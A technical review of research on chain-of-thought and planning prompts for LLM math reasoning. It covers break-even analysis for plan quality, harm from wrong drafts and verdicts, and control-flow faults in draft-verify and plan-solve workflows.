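In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared direct prompting with several CoT prompts on GSM8K, using three open models. Direct prompting gave the model only the question and left it free to reason. The examples in the CoT prompts were either GSM8K training problems with their human-written solutions or the same problems with the model's own correct solutions.

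| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written examples, best result | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Model-written examples, best result | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

The step-by-step sentence raised accuracy by only 2.3 points for both Mathstral and Qwen, but by 14.1 points for Llama, which sometimes gave its answer before working anything out. In one problem about mixing drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", calculated the correct total of 15 a few sentences later, then kept reasoning and changed its answer back to 16. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, worked through the same problem in order and got 15.

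Mathstral scored about 10 points lower with human-written examples than with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues think the model loses accuracy because it imitates the examples' style and format. The evidence that these examples hurt Qwen is weaker than they suggest. They write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with human-written examples, but their results table includes a score of 87.6%, only a point below its score with the question alone.

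The researchers predict that models will eventually do best with no reasoning instruction. In their experiments, however, adding "Let's think step by step" to the question still worked better than the question alone on all three models.

These results show that a fair test of planning needs a baseline prompt containing only the question. If a planning prompt scored 84% with Mathstral, it would beat the standard few-shot CoT baseline by about 10 points but only match the accuracy of the question alone. The method of extracting answers can create an even larger false gain. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's format and 86.9% when a second model call extracted it from the same solutions.

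In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting on eight commercial models. They used 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, so the results may not carry over to mathematics. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt. Their direct prompt told the model to answer without explanation or thinking, which makes it a weaker baseline than the question alone.

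"Think step by step" raised average accuracy for the five models without reasoning training. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the prompt made some models less consistent. The share of questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meincke and colleagues conclude that CoT can help with hard questions while introducing mistakes on easy ones. Planning prompts could have the same trade-off, which average accuracy alone would not show.

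The three reasoning models gained much less. Accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their requests took 20% to 80% longer. Even the models without reasoning training usually wrote some brief reasoning when given no instruction.

### How little room GSM8K leaves

GSM8K is now too easy to show much about planning. Wang and Zhang's four models are small by current standards, but without additional training they scored between 89.8% and 97.0% using CoT and a majority vote over 16 responses. GPT-4 had already reached 95.5% with a single response in Huang and colleagues' 2023 study.

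A model that scores 97% on GSM8K misses about 40 of the 1,319 problems. In 2023, PS+ lowered text-davinci-003's error rate from 43.6% to 40.7%, removing about one error in 15. If it removed the same share of the 97% model's errors, accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, or about three problems. A test on GSM8K could not reliably distinguish that gain from no effect.

MATH-500 also leaves stronger models little room to improve, since Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% on it before any further training. Harder tests leave more room, but some have too few problems to measure small differences. On the 2025 AIME, where each problem was worth 3.3 points, Wang and Zhang's models scored between 0% and 60% before further training. The same models scored between 21.1% and 66.0% on OlympiadBench, making it the most informative of their benchmarks for comparing prompts.

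### Training models to plan

Prompting a model to plan does not change its weights. Researchers have also trained models to plan, using examples or rewards, and these methods have produced larger gains than prompting. To attribute those gains to planning, however, researchers must separate its effect from that of extra training on mathematics.

Wang and Zhang's experiments allow this because they include an untrained model with a planning prompt and a model trained without plans. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the untrained model with CoT. It covers all four models on every benchmark except the AIME, which has too few problems to give reliable results. All results are majority votes over 16 responses.

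| Method | Training | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for an analysis and a plan | None | +0.6 |
| GRPO | Worked solutions, then rewards for right answers | +1.4 |
| Plan-Tuning | Plans from larger models | +1.1 |
| Plan Then Action | Guidance from larger models, then rewards for plans and answers | +0.6 |
| Wang and Zhang's method | Analyses and plans, then rewards for using them | +3.1 |

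GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that score above the group's average. Both earlier planning methods gained less than GRPO without plans. If Wang and Zhang had compared these methods only with the untrained model, most of the improvement would have looked like a benefit of planning.

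Their own method did better than all of these. It trains a model to write the same kind of analysis, which they call a "preplan", before its plan. Much larger models wrote the training examples, with Qwen3-235B producing the analyses and plans and DeepSeek-R1 the solutions. Wang and Zhang kept an example only if the answer was right and the analysis passed their check for premature solving. They first trained the models to imitate these examples, then used GRPO with this reward:

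R = R_answer + 0.1 × R_follow + 0.3 × R_format − 0.1 × R_spoiler

- R_answer is 1 for a right answer, with partial credit for a promising attempt.
- R_follow is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the plan follows the analysis, as judged by another model.
- R_format is 1 if the analysis, plan and solution appear in the right order and the final answer is in a box.
- R_spoiler grows as the analysis contains more signs of solving the problem too early.

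Without R_follow and R_spoiler, the two terms for the quality of the analysis, the average gain was only 0.9 points, less than GRPO achieved with no plan. Besides writing the extra stages, the model therefore had to learn to keep the analysis separate from the solution and to base its plan on the analysis.

Another experiment supports the claim that the trained models used their analyses. Wang and Zhang replaced each analysis with generic text unrelated to the problem, then let the model write its plan and solution as usual. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 2.2 to 6.4 points. Three of the four models scored slightly lower than before training, while Llama 3.1 8B kept part of its gain. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models had not seen this kind of text in training.

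The analysis may also address the misunderstandings that plan-and-solve did not reduce in 2023. Wang and Zhang used DeepSeek-V4 to identify the cause of each wrong answer on MATH-500. It attributed a large share of the two earlier planning methods' mistakes to not understanding what the problem required. By its count, the new method made substantially fewer such mistakes. A second judge, from the Qwen family, gave similar results. Wang and Zhang count overlooking a useful concept or a likely pitfall as a misunderstanding, so the category is broader than misreading the question.

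Responses were shorter despite the extra stages. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 1,470 tokens after this training, compared with 3,020 after GRPO without plans. The other three models used 5% to 11% fewer tokens. Wang and Zhang attribute the reduction to fewer detours, since a model with a clear plan is less likely to try several approaches.

The improvement was largest where the untrained model was weakest. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 55.2% to 65.8% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-4B rose from 96.0% to 97.2%. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.2 and 2.3 points.

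A plan can also be a choice of method, made before work on the problem begins. In *Plan Before Solving*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) left the solving model unchanged and trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adapter, to choose among four methods: written reasoning, code, external tools, and a combination of several solutions. They trained it on about 13,000 problems on which they had already run every method and scored each one for accuracy, quality of reasoning and speed. When the adapter's confidence is high, the system runs its top choice. When two methods are close, the system runs both, and when confidence is low, it runs all four and takes a vote.

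With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the solver, the system averaged 70.7% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 61.9% for the best single method. But tests of the system's individual parts on two of the datasets suggest that choosing a method accounted for only some of the improvement.

| System | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| CoT alone | 78.1% | 21.2% |
| Preferred method only | 76.0% | 28.6% |
| Preferred method, or two if they are close | 75.8% | 32.2% |
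| Full system, including the four-method vote | 86.7% | 46.2% |

Choosing one method in advance lowered accuracy on GSM8K but raised it by 7.4 points on MATH-500. On both datasets, accuracy rose most when the model had the option to run all four methods and vote. Voting across methods resembles self-consistency more than planning, and the comparison with a single CoT response doesn't account for the extra attempts.

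The 3.6-point rise on MATH-500 with two methods is also hard to explain. If the two answers differ, the vote is tied, and the paper's rule is to use the answer from the method the adapter prefers. Running the second method can therefore never change the final answer. The rise must have another cause, such as random variation between runs, so other differences of that size are doubtful too.

Finally, the baseline was weak. Qi and colleagues reported a CoT score of 21.2% on MATH-500, while Wang and Zhang measured 87.0% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using CoT and a vote over 16 responses. Voting explains part of that gap, but even the full routing system reached only 46.2%. Anyone using this model would do better to start with the instruction-tuned version and then test whether a planner improves accuracy.

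## How a wrong draft, plan or verdict spoils the next stage

Suppose the plan for the pens problem leaves out the faulty pens and has only two steps, finding the total number of pens and dividing it by the pack size. The solver calculates 3 × 24 = 72 and 72 ÷ 6 = 12, so it answers 12 packs instead of 9. A program that checked only the arithmetic and the order of the calls would find no error, because both are correct. The check for unused quantities described earlier would catch this mistake, but not a plan that misused the faulty quarter.

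Error propagation is when a mistake in one stage causes a mistake in a later one. It can happen with drafts and verdicts as well as plans. A model that reads a wrong draft may repeat the mistake, and one that reads a wrong verdict may change a right answer.

### How often the plan has to be right

Let p be the chance of a good plan, s₁ the solver's accuracy with a good plan and s₀ its accuracy with a bad one. The accuracy of the workflow is then:

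p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Suppose 80% of plans are good, and the solver is right 90% of the time with a good plan and 40% of the time with a bad one. The workflow's accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. If the solver is right 82% of the time without a plan, planning lowers accuracy by two percentage points, even though most plans are good.

To find the break-even point, call the accuracy without a plan n and set the two equal:

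p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = n

p = (n − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

The numerator is the points lost with a bad plan, and the denominator is that loss plus the points gained with a good plan. In the example, a bad plan loses 42 points and a good one gains 8, so 84% of the plans must be good for planning to break even.

In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) measured all three accuracies on GSM8K, with the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B as the solver. A diffusion model starts with a blank response and fills it in over many passes, working on all positions at once instead of writing one token after another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, and St Sauver put it in LLaDA's prompt. Other runs replaced the plan with a damaged or unsuitable one.

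| Added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sonnet's plan | 86.9% |
| The same plan, shuffled | 80.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.2% |
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| Sonnet's plan with the numbers changed | 74.5% |
| A plan for a different problem | 71.0% |
| A plausible plan with the wrong approach | 59.3% |

If a bad plan is like a plan for a different problem, planning breaks even when (75.6 − 71.0) / (86.9 − 71.0), or about 29%, of plans are good, so it could help even if most plans were bad. If a bad plan takes the wrong approach to the right problem, about 59% of plans must be good to break even.

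The higher figure is probably more realistic. St Sauver also had weaker models write the plans, and those from Llama 3.2 3B lowered LLaDA's accuracy to 68.8%, below its accuracy with plans written for different problems. A solver can more easily ignore a plan for an unrelated problem than one that misuses the right numbers.

Plans from the larger Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy slightly, to 74.0%, even though that model solved 82.0% of the problems on its own, more than LLaDA did. A planner can therefore be better than the solver at the task and still write plans that don't help. LLaDA's own plans made no detectable difference (74.9%), while plans from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet, raised accuracy to 82.3%.

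Changing the numbers in a plan lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 12.4 points compared with the intact plan, which erased the plan's entire benefit. St Sauver concludes that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers, because accuracy was only 1.1 points below the score with no plan. The comparison with the intact plan is more useful, and the drop it shows is another reason to keep calculated values out of a plan and to check the given ones against the problem.

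The 29% and 59% may not apply to other workflows. Some of Sonnet's plans were wrong, so accuracy with a consistently good plan would be a little higher than 86.9%. But some plans gave away the answer, which St Sauver estimates could account for up to 1.4 points of the gain. The formula also treats s₁ and s₀ as fixed, whereas a real planner probably makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, which the solver might have got wrong anyway, and writes most of its good plans for easy problems, where they help less.

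The type of solver may matter most. Sonnet's plans raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which writes one token at a time, by only 5.7 points. On 500 competition problems, Haiku's plans lowered the accuracy of LLaDA, a diffusion model, by 1.4 points but raised Llama's by 5.2. St Sauver suggests that diffusion models are more sensitive to a plan's quality because every position in the response can draw on the plan from the start. The experiments with deliberately bad plans used only LLaDA.

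### Which stage made the mistake

With Sonnet's plans, LLaDA still got 169 GSM8K problems wrong. St Sauver sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Right plan, wrong calculation | 100 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 |
| Wrong plan | 27 |
| No answer found | 11 |

LLaDA did not ignore the plan in any of the 169 cases, so the solver offers little protection when the plan is wrong. With a strong planner, though, wrong plans were a minor problem. Solving all 27 problems with wrong plans would have raised accuracy by 2.0 points, slightly less than the 2.4 points from reading the 31 badly formatted answers correctly.

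Even with the good plans, LLaDA failed some problems it had solved without one. It corrected 71.4% of its wrong answers but lost 7.7% of its right ones, a gain of about 230 problems and a loss of 77. At most 27 of the lost problems can be due to a wrong plan, so at least 50 had some other cause, such as a calculation error. On Countdown, a set of puzzles about combining numbers to reach a target, LLaDA's overall accuracy rose, but it lost 55% of the few puzzles it had solved alone.

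Replacing one stage at a time and checking whether the answer becomes right is quicker than reading every failure. Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Planner and Executor* for a workflow in which LLaDA wrote the plan and a small Llama model gave the answer. They counted a planning failure if Llama succeeded with a plan written by Llama, and an execution failure if LLaDA succeeded as the solver where Llama had failed.

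Planning failures were more common than execution failures on five of nine benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and school science. Execution failures were slightly more common on the four easier levels of DART, a collection of maths problems. The paper attributes most of the errors to the planner, but these counts don't support so strong a conclusion.

An error can count as both a planning failure and an execution failure, because either replacement may fix it. On a set of harder science questions, planning failures made up 57% of the errors and execution failures 55%. On the hardest level of DART, the two categories together covered at most 16% of the errors, and neither replacement would have helped with the rest.

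The solver in this experiment was supposed to answer without further reasoning, and its responses averaged 20 tokens or fewer on every benchmark except the AIME. Some execution failures may therefore have occurred because the solver did arithmetic without writing out the steps. A second attempt also fixes some answers by chance, so this method needs a rerun of the original workflow for comparison.

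### Plans that start well and then go wrong

A plan may also be right for its first few steps and wrong after that. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. For each task, an outside model wrote a useful list of steps and a plausible but misleading one, and a separate verifier checked that neither gave away the answer. The model under test then worked with no list, the useful list, the misleading list, the beginning of the useful list, or that beginning followed by misleading steps.

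The researchers tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 on mathematics, software engineering, web search and tool use. Good guidance raised the score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Bad guidance lowered it in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points.

The mathematics scores can go into the break-even formula, along with results for two Qwen3 models on the 2026 AIME.

| Model | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan | Break-even p |
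|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 87% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

GLM gained nothing from good plans, so it could break even only if every plan were good. The other models would need between 60% and 87% of their plans to be good to break even. These are rough estimates because the scores appear to come from sets of about 30 problems, and Gemini's gain from a good plan amounts to two problems. The bad plans were also deliberately bad, so they may do more harm than a planner's ordinary mistakes.

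Still, a planning stage can stop being worthwhile as the solver improves, because a solver that already does well can gain little from a good plan but lose a lot from a bad one. Bad plans didn't hurt larger models less, either. Qwen3-8B lost 26.7 points, compared with 20.0 for Qwen3-4B.

The comparison between incomplete plans and plans that went wrong partway is more encouraging.

| Model | Full good plan | Good beginning only | Good beginning, then misleading steps |
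|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.3% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.0% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Leaving out the later steps made almost no difference, but getting them wrong lowered scores by 10 to 37 points. Across all four types of task, the misleading continuation was worse than none in 10 of 12 cases. A planning prompt could therefore limit the plan to steps the model can give with high confidence. This is an inference from plans the researchers cut short, and a model may not be able to identify its own doubtful steps. A plan can also be too short to help. In St Sauver's experiments on Countdown, plans of 25 or 50 tokens lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with no plan, while plans of 100 tokens raised it by 12.

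Wang and colleagues also tried to train models to resist bad plans. They trained Qwen3-4B on misleading plans paired with correct solutions that didn't follow them. Afterwards, a bad plan lowered its accuracy by 6.7 points instead of 20.0, but a good plan now lowered it too, from 73.3% to 70.0%. The model had partly learned to disregard plans in general.

A further round of training, which rewarded right answers, made good plans useful again. Accuracy with a good plan returned to 80.0%, and the model handled bad plans better than before, though they still lowered accuracy by 16.7 points. But the training also raised accuracy without a plan from 66.7% to 73.3%, which raised the break-even point from 60% to about 71%.

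The earlier prompt, which instructs the solver to stop if a step contradicts the problem, needs no training. But it wouldn't help with the wrong plan for the pens. Dividing 72 pens into packs of six doesn't contradict any statement in the problem, so the solver could follow the instruction and still answer 12.

### Solving a problem with a wrong draft in view

When a verifier finds a mistake, many workflows ask a model to correct the draft, so the wrong solution is in the model's context as it writes a new one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that this makes a right answer less likely than starting from scratch.

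The researchers tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model solved the problems alone, then with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. They told the model to check each draft step by step, judge whether it was correct and write a complete solution. The drafts were real failed attempts by the strongest open models on each task. The researchers used only problems that these strongest models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, because a second attempt could matter on those.

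On competition mathematics, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of most open models by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38 points, depending on the competition. Two of the smallest models did slightly better with a wrong draft on one competition, where they had solved few problems without one. The losses were often larger on other tasks, such as 20 to 43 points on the Game of 24, a number puzzle.

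Frontier models lost much less. Averaged over four competitions, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by 2.9 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.7. Because of the expense, the researchers tested these models only on competition mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems per competition. It is therefore unclear how frontier models would have done on the tasks where open models lost the most.

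Every draft in these tests was wrong, so a correct answer after reading one counts as a repair. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), GPT-OSS-20B repaired 20.5% of the wrong drafts but solved 58.6% of the same problems from scratch. Discarding the wrong drafts and starting over would have produced nearly three times as many correct answers.

Several wrong drafts can do more harm than one. Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the Game of 24 puzzles with no draft, 43.4% after one wrong draft and 25.5% after two. A workflow that passes along every rejected draft could therefore make each new attempt less likely to succeed. Correct drafts generally helped, though some models still struggled when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones.

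Cheng and colleagues tested the mix of right and wrong drafts that occurs in practice by having GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly try to improve its own previous answer. Its accuracy fell gradually from round to round, whereas with self-consistency it rose with the number of attempts.

### Measuring how much of the draft survives

To find out whether models were reusing the reasoning in wrong drafts, the researchers needed to measure how similar two solutions were, which they could do with the Game of 24. In this game, the player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must use each once to make 24, combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

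Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the wrong draft is 8 × 6 ÷ (4 + 2), which equals 8. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2) = 24, a correct solution at a distance of 1 from the draft. Another correct solution, 4 × 8 − 6 − 2, is much further away because it combines the numbers in a different order.

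Models' solutions were closer, on average, to a wrong draft when the draft was in their context than when it wasn't. Together with the fall in accuracy, this suggests that models kept parts of the wrong approach even in solutions meant to replace it, though similarity isn't a fault in itself, as the example shows. The instructions had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, which could have explained the similarity, but the similarity remained after the researchers removed that permission.

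### Why labelling the draft wrong is not enough

A wrong draft can influence the next solution even when the model is told that the draft is wrong. In their prompt, Cheng and colleagues said several times that the draft was incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer. The model's solutions to the Game of 24 still resembled the drafts more than solutions written from scratch did.

The effect on accuracy varied greatly. On the Game of 24, the label raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to the 78.3% it scored without a draft. On the HMMT problems, Nemotron-32B, an open model from Nvidia, recovered from 65.5% to 77.1%, compared with 80.4% without a draft. But GPT-OSS-120B fell further, from 48.5% to 40.0%. On a general-knowledge test, five of the six models compared did better with a labelled draft than with none, by up to 13.0 points, while GPT-OSS-20B did 8.1 points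 worse. Those questions are multiple choice, so ruling out one option may help by itself.

Recognising that a draft was wrong didn't reliably protect a model from it either. When Nemotron-32B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it solved 85.7% of the HMMT problems, more than the 80.4% it solved alone. GPT-OSS-20B solved only 33.9% in such cases, compared with 57.2% of the same problems alone. This comparison should favour the drafts, because a model is more likely to spot a draft's mistake when it understands the problem.

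### Hiding, cleaning or restarting

Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning the draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft. In the second, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful given that strategy. The table averages their results for six open models on HMMT, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a test of reasoning about short programs (CRUXEval).

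| What the model saw besides the problem | HMMT | GPQA | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 55% | 69% |
| Wrong draft, with instructions to check it | 43% | 33% | 51% |
| Wrong draft, without those instructions | 49% | 29% | 52% |
| Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | 47% | 47% | 59% |
| Revised draft | 59% | 36% | 62% |
| Filtered draft | 58% | 54% | 61% |

Hiding the draft matched or beat every other method, apart from negligible differences. It also used the least compute, since cleaning at least doubles the amount needed. Revision worked on the competition problems but barely helped on the science questions, perhaps because the wrong draft also influences the model that revises it. Filtering was more dependable, and it raised Nemotron-32B's score on HMMT from the 80.4% it achieved alone to 92.0%.

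The table makes hiding the draft look better than it would be in a real workflow, where some drafts are right and worth keeping. A reasonable compromise is to show the draft to the verifier but not to the model that writes the replacement. If the verifier approves the draft, the orchestrator returns it. If not, the orchestrator sends the original question to a new call, without the draft or the verdict. This still fails when the verifier approves a wrong draft, and a new attempt won't help with problems the model nearly always gets wrong.

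Cheng and colleagues tested training, instead of separate calls, as a way to make a model restart. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The model learned to reuse a draft it judged correct, and otherwise to solve the problem as though it had seen no draft. With wrong drafts, accuracy rose by 23.1 points on the 2024 AIME but by only 1.9 to 6.6 points on three other competitions. Accuracy with wrong drafts was still 11 to 31 points below the original model's accuracy without a draft, and the trained model made worse use of correct drafts than the original did.

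### When a verdict depends on the word "previous"

A wrong verdict can spoil a draft that was right. Ekekezie studied verdicts that go wrong because two stages interpret the same word differently. In one example, a patient who took 15 mg of a drug until six weeks ago now takes 20 mg. A model recommends 25 mg and must name "the previous dose" to return to if there are side effects. The safe dose to return to is the current 20 mg, but the "Previous Dose" field in the patient's record contains 15 mg.

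The experiment tested the last stage of a draft-verify-revise workflow. A model read the draft and the verifier's objection to it, then judged whether the objection was right. Ekekezie wrote the drafts and objections in advance, with help from Claude, so that only the final judgment could vary. Each of the ten examples had three versions. The table combines results for six models at various reasoning levels, 21 settings in all.

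| Draft | Verifier's objection | Wrong final judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg (right) | Wrong: the field contains 15 mg | 31% |
| 15 mg (wrong) | Right, with the reason explained | 4% |
| 15 mg (wrong) | Right, but without that reason | 21% |

Ekekezie scored each setting by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right objections accepted and the share of wrong objections rejected. A model that accepted every objection would score 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with its reasoning switched off and 0.942 at its highest level of reasoning. Without reasoning, it accepted all the wrong objections and rejected most of the right ones, because it usually chose whatever matched the field called "previous".

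Changing the model was a cheaper remedy than adding reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at its low setting for about 0.3 cents per judgment, while GPT-5.2 at its highest setting cost 5.6 cents. But ten examples are too few to show which model would do better on other ambiguous words. The right value was also always in the field called "current", so a model could have scored perfectly by always choosing that field, without working out what "previous" meant.

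Models often mentioned the right interpretation and then dismissed it. They made 178 wrong judgments when the verifier explained the reason for a correct objection. According to a separate model that analysed the written justifications, all 178 mentioned that reverting could mean returning to the dose before the proposed change, but 176 still relied on the field's name.

Ekekezie's advice is to state what each such word refers to at every stage. For the dosage example, the prompts could say:

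```
Dose until six weeks ago: 15 mg
Dose the patient takes now: 20 mg
If the new dose causes side effects, return to the dose the patient takes now.
```

The study didn't test prompts like this. The nearest evidence is that wrong judgments fell from 21% to 4% when the verifier explained which dose it meant and why. That comparison is imperfect because most of the unexplained objections also confusingly denied that 15 mg was the previous dose, then said that the record gave the previous dose as 15 mg. Some models may therefore have rejected the argument rather than its conclusion.

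Ekekezie tested removing the verifier's labels, such as "hallucinations" and a risk level, while keeping its explanation. Balanced accuracy improved significantly in 4 of the 21 settings, by between 0.04 and 0.12, and didn't fall significantly in any. Removing such labels is easy, but explaining the objection clearly probably matters more.

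## When steps run in the wrong order, are skipped or never stop

Suppose the classifier drafts "technical" for the message about the double charge and the crashed app. The verifier correctly answers "billing", but the program returns the variable that still holds the draft, so the complaint goes to the wrong team.

This is a control-flow fault, in which the program skips or repeats a stage, runs stages out of order, takes the wrong branch or gives a stage the wrong input. A better model may fix a fault of content, such as a wrong plan or verdict, but it would not fix the program in this example.

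| Fault | Scheme | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| No plan written | Plan-then-solve | The response opens with a calculation and has no numbered steps. |
| Solving begun inside the plan | Plan-then-solve | The plan contains equals signs, or numbers that aren't in the problem. |
| Verification skipped | Draft-then-verify | There is a final label but no verdict on it. |
| Verdict that the program can't parse | Draft-then-verify | The verifier wrote "Mostly right, but see below", and the verdict field is empty. |
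| Wrong branch taken | Both | The verdict is CHANGE but the final label is the rejected draft, or the solver wrote PLAN ERROR and the program extracted a number anyway. |
| Revision loop with no limit | Both | The same two calls alternate, and the token count keeps rising. |
| Stale or missing input | Both | The verifier's prompt contains an earlier draft, another customer's message or a blank. |

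Some of these faults are common. Wang and colleagues found no plan in 10 of 100 PS responses, and Laban and colleagues could extract a label from only 82% of the second replies in the FlipFlop experiment.

The final answer seldom shows which fault occurred. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) analysed 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. It notes that the same symptom can come from the model, the orchestration, an outside tool or the infrastructure. For each stage, a useful log therefore records the full input, the raw reply, the value the program extracted and the stage that ran next.

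### Why one prompt can't guarantee the order

A prompt might tell a model to draft a label, check it and then answer. These instructions make some continuations more likely than others, but the model doesn't execute them step by step as a computer executes a program. It can give the final label first, or write "Checked" without checking anything.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 15 open models follow a procedure spelled out completely in the prompt. Each step was a single operation on earlier results, such as adding the second result to the third. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps.

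Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of first errors that involved skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result rose from 22.5% with 5 steps to 36.3% with 95. Even with 5 steps, the program could not extract an answer from 28.8% of the responses counted as wrong. One large model, gpt-oss-120b, often answered very early without writing out the steps.

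A right answer doesn't prove that a model followed the procedure, either. Seven of those ten models got 12% to 20% of the problems right despite a wrong intermediate step.

Most draft-then-verify and plan-then-solve prompts have fewer than five stages, so the results for long procedures matter less for them. The 63% average also includes two models with very low accuracy at every length.

### Imposing the order from outside

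In *IMPROMPT*, Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) designed a small language for writing prompts as programs, with variables, conditions and loops. One of their programs assesses whether a use of copyrighted material is fair use. If the new work is highly transformative, the model must assess its commercial impact. If not, the model must decide whether the work is parody or critique.

They wrote two compilers that translate such a program into requests to a model. The baseline compiler puts the whole program into one prompt, with tags around each condition and branch. This compiler restricts the form of the output, but the model has to follow the right branch by itself. The stepwise compiler sends one instruction at a time. It has the model judge whether the work is transformative, accepts only "true" or "false", and lets ordinary code choose the branch. The model never receives the instructions for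 the other branch, so it can't follow them by mistake.

This guarantees that the steps run in order, but not that the answers are correct. Each call also receives everything from the earlier calls, so hiding the draft from a verifier would require an addition to the language. Wu and colleagues describe this addition but did not build it.

They tested both compilers on three small models, using 276 yes-or-no questions about American tax law and 67 tests of labelling, extracting and reformatting text. They also tried a prompt that described each task in ordinary language.

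| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Baseline compiler | Stepwise compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Tax law | Phi-3.5 Mini | 49.3% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Tax law | Gemma 2 9B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| Labelling | Llama 3.2 1B | 29.9% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Labelling | Phi-3.5 Mini | 38.8% | 34.3% | 79.1% |
| Labelling | Gemma 2 9B | 74.6% | 44.8% | 70.1% |

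The labelling rows combine the published results for five tasks. The paper's text gives 14.9% for Llama with the plain prompt, which doesn't match its results for the individual tasks.

Stepwise execution was the most accurate method on the tax questions for all three models, but random guessing would score 50%, and Llama beat the baseline by about four questions. On the labelling tests, stepwise execution doubled Phi's accuracy, but the other two models scored lower than with the plain prompt. Much of Gemma's loss came from a task that required looping through sentences and putting HTML tags around each one. Gemma scored 77.8% on it with the plain prompt and 27.8% stepwise, while the smaller Phi scored 94.4% stepwise. On one of the extraction tasks, Llama scored 55.6% with the baseline compiler and 0% stepwise.

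Stepwise execution made more calls but used fewer tokens on the tax questions, with a median of about 350, compared with 1,200 to 1,500 for the baseline compiler. The baseline probably used more because its prompt contains the entire program, including branches the model doesn't need. Wu and colleagues call stepwise execution "usually cheaper" on the labelling tests but give no figures for the exceptions.

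The experiment measured accuracy but didn't check whether the models skipped steps when they had the whole program in one prompt. Shorter, simpler requests may explain part of the gain.

Running the steps from outside can also introduce faults if a model still chooses the next step. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *AIOS Compiler*, built an early system of this kind and warned that a wrong choice can change the final result. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, found that the harm from such choices can outweigh the benefit of outside control.

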